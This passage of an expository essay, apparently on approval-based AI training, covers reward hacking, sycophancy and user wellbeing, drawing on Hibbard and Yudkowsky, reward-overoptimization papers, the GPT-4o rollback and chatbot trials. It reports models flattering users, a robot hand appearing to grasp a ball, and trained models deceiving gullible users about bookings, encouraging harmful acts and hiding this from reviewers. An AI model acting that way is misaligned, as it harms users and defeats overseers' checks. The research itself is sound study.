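Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every option on a list, which is possible only in a very small world. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm instead, and also found rewards that improved learning more than the task's own reward did. None of these agents looked after anyone else, so the experiments are relevant to care only through the general point about limited learners.

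This means that developers can't rely on selecting machines for people's actual welfare to avoid ones that chase smiles. Suppose a developer can measure exactly how many of a care robot's visits do the patient good, and keeps the robots with the highest totals. Each robot makes 200 visits and does no good until it has learned how to earn its internal reward. One type has an internal reward for smiles, which come at once, so it learns in 20 visits. Another has an internal reward for better health, which takes longer to show, so it needs 150 visits.

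If what makes patients smile also helps them 90% of the time, the smile robot helps on 162 of its remaining 180 visits, and the health robot helps on all of its remaining 50. The developer keeps the smile robots, even though the score counts only real benefit. The health robots would win by 1,850 to 1,782 if each robot had 2,000 visits. They would also win, by 50 to 36, with 200 visits and patients who were helped by only 20% of what made them smile. To get a robot that seeks health, the developer would need to include such patients in the selection or give the robots longer to learn.

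So a selected drive can be a proxy even when selection scores the right thing. The networks that Enquist and Arak evolved showed the unwanted preference on patterns that selection had never tested. Here, selection favors the proxy within the tested range because the proxy helps there.

### A proposal to reward machines for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to design the reward himself. He was responding to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey laws against harming people. Hibbard thought that laws are always ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. Learning machines need a basis for choosing which behaviour to repeat, and he proposed that it be a love for all humans.

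His plan began with fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as inborn emotional values. Human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing, and unhappiness would discourage it. The design resembles Ackley and Littman's in that a fixed evaluation guides changeable behaviour, but here engineers supply the evaluation.

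Besides reading people's current expressions, Hibbard wanted machines to predict their future happiness, health and wealth, and to use those predictions as values. This would count against cheering someone up today in a way that made them miserable next year.

Hibbard also warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness. Suppose nine people score 8 for happiness and one scores 2. The average is 7.4, but it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. His model for a machine's values was a mother who values each child and gives most attention where it is needed. In a 2002 paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he added that machines would simulate human social interactions in detail to learn how to handle conflicts between people and other "ambiguities of human happiness."

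### The tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The recogniser would have learned from real people, so it might never have had to learn to tell a person's smile from a mere smiling shape. If a microscopic smiling shape produced the same reward, a powerful machine could make far more of them than there will ever be people.

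Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone who could build a super-intelligence could also build a recogniser that such shapes would not fool. People can easily tell a smiley face from a happy person, so he saw no reason to assume that a far more capable machine couldn't.

He was probably right that the machine would know the difference, but that knowledge might not affect what it seeks. In the 2001 plan, the simple machines' recogniser becomes the fixed source of reward for the complex ones, so a complex machine could learn a great deal about human happiness without changing the recogniser. Similarly, someone who knows that an artificially sweetened drink contains no sugar still tastes it as sweet and may well prefer it to water.

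Hibbard could answer that engineers should make the recogniser as good as the rest of the machine. That would help, but the recogniser's task would be much harder than telling photographs apart, because the machine would be searching for whatever gives the most reward. If the recogniser wrongly accepts one shape in a million, a machine that considers a billion shapes will find about a thousand wrongly accepted shapes, and it would need only one that is easy to produce.

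Yudkowsky's scenario is a thought experiment with its own weak points. It requires a machine powerful enough to rearrange matter on a huge scale with nobody able to stop it, and it assumes that reward keeps growing with the number of smiles. If the reward reached its maximum once every living person was happy, the machine would gain nothing by making extra faces. The scenario also leaves out the health and wealth measures in Hibbard's column, though a machine might also find ways to satisfy those without helping anyone.

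Engineers might instead try to define the machine's goal as people's welfare, as the machine best understands it. Its aims would then change as it learned more, and it would stop pursuing a shape once it learned that the shape was not a person. Yudkowsky's outcome is therefore not inevitable. But someone still has to specify welfare, or give the machine evidence from which to learn it, and Hibbard's evidence consisted largely of expressions. The detailed simulations in his 2002 paper would not solve this problem either, since a machine that predicts people's reactions well can use the predictions to help them or just to make them look happy.

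### When the caregiver makes the cue

The tiny faces resemble the dummy eggs that biologists gave to gulls, but the gull did not make the egg. In Yudkowsky's scenario the machine makes the dummy and then responds to it. The image is memorable, but it can distract from cases in which the smile is real and belongs to a real person:

| What the machine does | Is a person really smiling? | Is the person better off? |
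|---|---|---|
| Solves the person's problem | Yes | Yes |
| Hides bad news the person needs | Yes | No |
| Gives a harmful drug that lifts the mood | Yes | No |
| Makes tiny smiling shapes | No | No |

Hibbard's reply deals only with the last row. Even a perfect recogniser of smiles, or of happy feelings, would reward the machine for hiding the news and for giving the drug, because the person really is smiling and may really feel happy. Hibbard's predictions of future happiness and health might catch both cases, if the machine predicted the harm.

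A machine can end up in these rows without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose a medical assistant sometimes gives worried patients a full explanation and sometimes tells them that everything is fine. Patients smile after 30% of the explanations and 80% of the reassurances. A learning rule like Ackley and Littman's would make reassurance more common, for ill and healthy patients alike, because the rule responds only to the rise in the evaluation.

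Some of the cuckoo's hosts have evolved to look more carefully, but a machine rewarded for smiles would not learn to do so, because rejecting the smiles that did people no good would only reduce its reward.

The early simulations could not have produced this failure in full. Ackley and Littman's agents could only move around, and Singh's agents could make themselves less thirsty only by drinking. None of them could make a picture of food that would pass their evaluation. A machine that talks to people has many more ways to affect its cue, as Hibbard's column unintentionally shows. He thought it dangerous to make machines want to be with people, so he suggested rewarding machines when people want to be with them. He expected such a machine to try to attract company without forcing itself on anyone. It could do that by being kind and interesting, or by gradually persuading a lonely person that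 nobody else understands them.

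## Selection by human approval, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained machines by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour looked better. One machine, a robotic hand, was supposed to learn to grasp a ball, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite it as having learned only to appear to do so. The hand resembles Hibbard's smile-seeking machine more than any bird, because it produced the misleading sight itself. Nobody had to design it to deceive, and the same was true of the medical assistant that learned to reassure its patients.

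### The best of a thousand answers

Suppose people's approval of an answer equals its benefit to them plus an unrelated error, such as the effect of a pleasant tone. Suppose also that benefit and error each follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A developer has a model write 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest approval.

Approval then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's approval averages about 4.6. Gao and colleagues give a rule for how much of that approval reflects welfare. The expected share is the variance of welfare divided by the sum of the variances of welfare and error, which here is one half.

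| Variance of the error | Winner's approval | Winner's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 10.25 | 1.0 |

As the error grows, the winner looks better but does less good. Selection still beats picking an answer at random, which has an expected welfare of zero, and selecting from more answers helps further. With an error variance of 9, the best-looking of a million answers has an expected welfare of about 1.5. The winner looks better than it is, as a dummy egg does to a gull, but unlike the egg it does some good on average.

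The result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are much rarer than in a heavy-tailed one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is heavy-tailed and welfare is not, the expected welfare of the selected answers can fall back to that of unselected ones.

For example, an answer could reach an approval of 10 with 5 points of welfare and 5 of error, or with no welfare and 10 points of error. If both quantities are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. If instead the chance of a large error falls only with the cube of its size, the answer with no welfare is about 30,000 times as likely as the even split. In that case, almost every answer with very high approval is rated so highly because of one huge error.

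Kwa and colleagues showed that the usual penalty for moving far from earlier behaviour may not prevent this. Suppose one answer in 100 million gets a mistaken score of a million points. A model that gives such an answer once in 10,000 times raises its average score by about 100, but the penalty is tiny because almost all its behaviour stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether real ones have heavy-tailed errors. One model gave 16,000 texts written by a language model scores that looked roughly normal. They proved that when errors are not heavy-tailed and are unrelated to welfare, weakening the penalty lets welfare rise without limit, but they doubted that errors are unrelated to welfare in practice. A cap on the reward would rule out the catastrophic case, much as a brood's appetite may limit what a cuckoo can get from its hosts.

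### A true score that rises and then falls

With normal errors, welfare should keep rising as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues tested whether it does. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by keeping the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

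They fitted these formulas to the true score *R*:

- best of *n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from what the model originally wrote. The constant *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets how soon the gain reverses. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the best-of-*n* score would peak at 1.25 when *d* reached 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and would fall back to zero when *d* reached 5. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

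Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it might keep scoring answers higher as they got longer, without limit. Staddon made the same argument about egg sizes, and the reward model is like the gull with the oversized egg. But the gull both judges the egg and cares for it, while the reward model only scores answers. The care comes from the language model, which learns from those scores to produce answers that correspond to the oversized eggs.

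Those experiments used now-old models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline.

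More data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted the peak gain in the true score to a constant plus a multiple of √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Increasing *M* 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log *M*) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The true scores in that work did not always follow a normal curve, so the best-of-1,000 calculation is a simplification.

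All three studies used a model to judge what was truly good. They show how a prediction of approval fails under selection, but not whether approval itself differs from welfare. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation.

### Raters who prefer agreement

A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would still pass on the raters' tastes. Raters may favor agreement, which would encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined people's choices between pairs of answers in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They described each pair by 23 features and used a simple statistical model to test which ones predicted the choice. The model was right for 71.3% of the pairs it had not seen, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter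 network trained on the same data. Other features being equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

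| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. In each dataset, the most common result was a tie. In the last column, website visitors clearly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while the annotators in five countries slightly favoured answers that did not. This difference suggests that the choice of judges and instructions matters a good deal.

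Even a modest preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In their mathematical model, training multiplies the chance of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is now the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 40% with *β* = 1 and about 65% with *β* = 2. If corrections scored one point more instead, training with *β* = 1 would cut agreement to about 8%. If the language model never agreed with the false belief before training, the rate would stay at zero.

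Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions but rarer on the rest, so selection by approval does not always increase flattery.

Flattery that wins approval is a cue the caregiver makes, but it often works on a paid rater rather than the user. A rater may side with the user out of politeness or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. ChatGPT users judge answers to their own questions when they click thumbs-up.

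### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

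Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were working on related problems. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

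The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same cue as the training. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would score well on them whether or not it helped anyone. Robertson and Hutto asked biologists who claim to have found a trap to measure fitness separately from preference, and OpenAI had no comparable measure for this behaviour.

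By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
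- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some versions before release

This is the clearest large-scale case of a caregiver producing the cue it responds to, because users sincerely approved of a model that training had made better at winning their approval. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolated the thumbs-up signal, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain. Unlike a population of warblers, the company could reverse the change within days.

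### Rankings by public vote

Approval also selects among finished models. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers quote in their announcements.

Voters respond to style as well as content. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, reports that controlling for the length and formatting of answers changed the ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers, which adds 0.4 to its score. Under the formula that reward models use, that model would win about 60% of the votes. Controlling for style means estimating the 0.4 from many votes and subtracting it.

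LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the control to emojis and emotional tone. LMArena cautioned that the analysis was observational, so a positive tone might just go along with better answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) gives more direct evidence that style can outweigh content. Its judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *From Lists to Emojis* found that exploiting such biases can raise a model's public ranking, and that adding less than 1% biased data was enough to create a strong bias.

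Long, heavily formatted answers may work as exaggerated cues. Length and headings often accompany careful work, so a voter in a hurry can reasonably take them as signs of it. But a longer answer may also be more useful, whereas a gull gets nothing from a larger dummy egg. The gulls preferred ever larger eggs, but these studies don't show that voters keep preferring longer answers beyond any normal length.

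In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena that it had adapted to this kind of contest. Meta's announcement gave this version's score as 1417, but Meta released a different model for download. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted both statements on his blog.

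LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised model consistently wrote longer and more formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. AiNews reported that LMArena ranked the released model below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The released model was still decent, since Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking when it came out.

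The Llama entry was something like an impostor, because people who relied on the ranking could take votes for one model as evidence about another. Unlike a begging chick, which eats the food it wins, the customised model won votes that stood to benefit the released model. The voters were not deceived, since they saw the answers they voted for. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the rules did not expressly forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". LMArena later tightened its rules.

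### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Recent models differ widely in how often they agree when they should not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of undue agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The newest models tested, Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors.

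The models were also more sycophantic when the message signalled that the user was closed to disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% when it signalled openness. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised the overall rate by about 7 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. Every model became more sycophantic with the matching profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

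If approval caused all this, sycophancy should appear mainly when developers train a model on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked three small open models after each stage of training. Before the preference stage, developers tune the text-predicting base model on examples of good responses to instructions. Averaged over the three models, the sycophancy scores were:

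| Test | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. That stage raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Instruction tuning made the models better at defending correct answers but much more inclined to side with users and protect their self-image. These results are evidence against preference training as the only cause, but human approval may still have contributed, because the instruction-tuning examples may reflect what people approve of.

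Such scores can mix together how firmly a model prefers its answer and how far a suggestion shifts that preference. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately by testing 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. If a model's answer leads by 2 points on their scale and a suggestion takes away 3, the model switches. A model with a lead of 4 would keep its answer, although the suggestion influenced it just as much.

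Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. These models had learned to predict text and had not been selected by human approval. In that text, people presumably often accept what professors say. This part of sycophancy has no parallel in the birds or the smile-seeking machine.

Giving way in conversation came from further training instead. When the user merely objected, with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while all the further-trained versions gave way more often. When the user's objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. They responded to the objection much as a warbler responds to an open mouth, with little regard for the other information they had.

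By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that base models were the most likely to drop a correct answer. Differences between the tests may explain this. They used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons and citations, and the models answered in their own words. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark they adapted, points out that the benchmark varies the strength and timing of challenges together. Sycophancy rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

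### What reduces it

The most direct remedy is to subtract points from the reward when a model endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, where agreement scored one point too many, a one-point penalty would keep the rate at its original 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase while changing the rest of the training as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then choosing the highest-scoring of several answers.

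Such a penalty needs a detector of undue agreement, and that detector also responds to cues. A model could learn to support a false belief by leaving out inconvenient facts, which is harder to detect than saying "you're right". Bronze-cuckoos seem to have evolved to evade detection in a similar way when their hosts began to reject chicks that looked wrong.

Developers can also change what the judge rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values they thought likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers trained a small model on each set of instructions, and on opposite instructions that played the value down. Undue agreement averaged 39.9% with instructions that rewarded the values, 36.9% with the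 opposite instructions and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Playing the values down therefore lowered undue agreement by only about one percentage point compared with the neutral judge.

The later stages of ordinary training also sometimes reduced sycophancy. In SmolLM3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, the rate of dropping correct answers fell from 53.4% after instruction tuning to 42.6% in the final version. In OLMo 3, however, the rate rose from 60.5% to 67.9% over the same stages. Because so much sycophancy arises before these stages, they recommend changing the text and examples that models learn from first.

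Undue agreement can sometimes be reduced without training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the effect of a user's profile shrank from about 7 points to 3.9 when a long, unrelated technical conversation came between the profile and the question. They suggest that an assistant might leave the profile out when a question calls for correction. The lowest rates of undue agreement in their comparison were close to zero, but the comparison does not show which changes in training achieved this.

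## Where approval and welfare have been measured apart, 2024 to 2026

Tests of sycophancy measure only the model's answer, so they can't show whether the person who received it ended up worse off. A flattered user may ignore the flattery, or may have needed some encouragement. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to measure how much people liked what a system did separately from how it affected them or others.

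### What a test has to measure

Besides a record of approval, such as a rating or a choice between two systems, a test needs a separate measure of how people fared. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to leave her job, and it tells her at once that she deserves better. She clicks thumbs-up and resigns. Researchers could follow her case in several ways:

| Measure | In her case | What it can miss |
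|---|---|---|
| Momentary satisfaction | The thumbs-up | Anything that happens later |
| Later judgment | Whether she regrets resigning six months on | Harm she never discovers |
| Health or functioning | Her sleep, loneliness and income | What she cares about most |
| Effects on others | How her family and colleagues fared | How she fared |

Philosophers disagree about which of these matters to her welfare. If welfare consists of pleasant experience, the thumbs-up is a small part of it. If it consists of getting what she would want if she were well informed, her later judgment is better evidence. Others hold that health, knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. If an assistant keeps an untalented novelist happy by convincing him that he is a genius, he is doing well on the first account and badly on the last. Researchers who report harm have usually assumed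 one of these accounts, often without saying so.

Reported satisfaction is still evidence about welfare on all these accounts, because people know about their own pain, boredom and worry in ways that no outside measure can match. When approval and another measure disagree, the other measure may be the mistaken one. Approval becomes less reliable evidence when the system has been selected for winning it. Any other measure, including a loneliness questionnaire, would also become less reliable if developers trained on the answers.

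### Simulated users who could be won over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In the four settings they built, users talked about personal problems, tried to book travel, asked whether to do something risky, or discussed politics. A separate model judged whether the answers were harmful, so the experiment measured approval and harm separately, although both measures came from models.

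The main model had already had safety training and at first almost always behaved well. Over a few rounds of training on ratings, approval rose while its answers got worse. It began encouraging users to act on harmful desires, such as a desire to take drugs, and telling them that failed bookings had gone through.

In that version every user could be persuaded to approve of a harmful answer, which is unrealistic. So in the setting about personal problems, the researchers made most users independent-minded and rewarded the model for giving them sound advice. Only a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, rated harmful encouragement highly. The model learned to distinguish the two groups and treated only the minority badly, even when they made up just 2% of users. It also did this when the descriptions did not explicitly say that these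 users were gullible.

Training favours this because a model that sorts its users gets the most approval. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice and 20 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement gets 20, and giving each user what they approve of gets all 1,000. The sorting is also hard to catch, because a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. A caring person would take more care with someone who seemed unusually dependent, but the trained model responded to the same signs with less care.

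Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each training round helped more, but not reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, which was harder to detect.

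Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language gave little warning, because the harmful models often scored about the same as they had before training. When 2% of users were open to harmful encouragement, there was no difference in scores. The added safety examples improved the scores but did not make the model much safer for the users it was harming.

When the researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful answer as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result is a reason not to treat a system's talk of people's welfare as evidence that it serves their welfare.

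No real person took part in the experiment, which is its obvious weakness. The researchers wrote the rules for when simulated users approved of harm, and they admit that one setting, in which users who took the risk always had a good experience, was unrealistic. The experiment shows only that if a few real users reward harmful answers and leave some trace of who they are, this kind of training can teach a model to identify them. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people judged the answers, and training on human feedback led models to mislead those judges on factual and coding questions, where less was at stake.

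### Ratings of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examined 1.5 million real conversations between people and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for potential disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation might lead a person to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

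People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings that were checked against human ratings fell within one step of them.

The most common kind of severe case, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers chose for illustration, that would be about 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

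Sharma and colleagues also studied a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it does not arise simply because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

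The ratings changed when the transcript contained signs that harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up fell well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it, but stayed above average where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users apparently gave lower ratings for harm only when they had noticed it. Asking them again later would not solve this, because most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

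These comparisons are observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. People who click a rating may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to hand decisions over, and a person who values that could reasonably deny that it harms them. The study's definition gives great weight to forming one's own judgments. Someone who thinks welfare consists of feeling well would interpret the same ratings more favorably.

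Models do not necessarily learn to give the replies users rate highly, either. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, they had Claude write up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. Users apparently preferred such replies, but this reward model neither favoured them nor selected against them.

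### Trials that followed people for weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences in outcome come from the kinds of people who would choose each system. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

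People who used the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better straight afterwards and felt more understood than people who used the neutral one. Over the three weeks, they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, and their general mood was no different. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to keep using the flattering one. Those people were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

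The gap between approval and this other measure is real but small, at 0.19 points in social satisfaction, and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory. Like approval, it is a report of satisfaction, but with friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being understood so easily by a machine raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, the friendships themselves might be no worse, at least for now.

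Approval can also change with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants never found the friendly versions noticeably more helpful.

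But attachment increased over the month. People with the friendly versions were sadder when conversations ended, and increasingly so, while they felt less understood by the chatbot. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. A one-day test would have led a developer to overestimate how much people would like the friendly versions a month later.

People in the trial liked moderately friendly versions best, and the friendliest versions put some of them off. Hailman found a similar limit to exaggeration in gull chicks, which pecked no more at a very long bill than at a normal one.

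Other trials measured how people fared without comparing it closely with what they approved of. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, both loneliness and time spent with other people fell slightly. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused either change. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw less of others and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone who became lonelier during the month might have talked more as a result.

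In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or playing word games as a control. After three weeks, they found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more, but this measure counted good and bad effects alike. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

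*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students given an AI companion designed for wellness gained in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students not given one. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

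*Tailored to you* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, people said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to the study's title, the advice did not improve their wellbeing. People do not follow advice blindly, though. *Tailored to you* also mentions an experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons.

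The trials are poor evidence that a few minutes a day with an agreeable chatbot makes the average adult unhappier. They are better evidence that liking a chatbot is a weak guide to whether it does any good. Most lasted a month or less and assigned only a little chatbot use each day, so they reveal little about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. They also averaged results across all participants, so if 2% had been badly harmed, as in the simulation, the averages would hardly have changed.

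### The person who is not in the conversation

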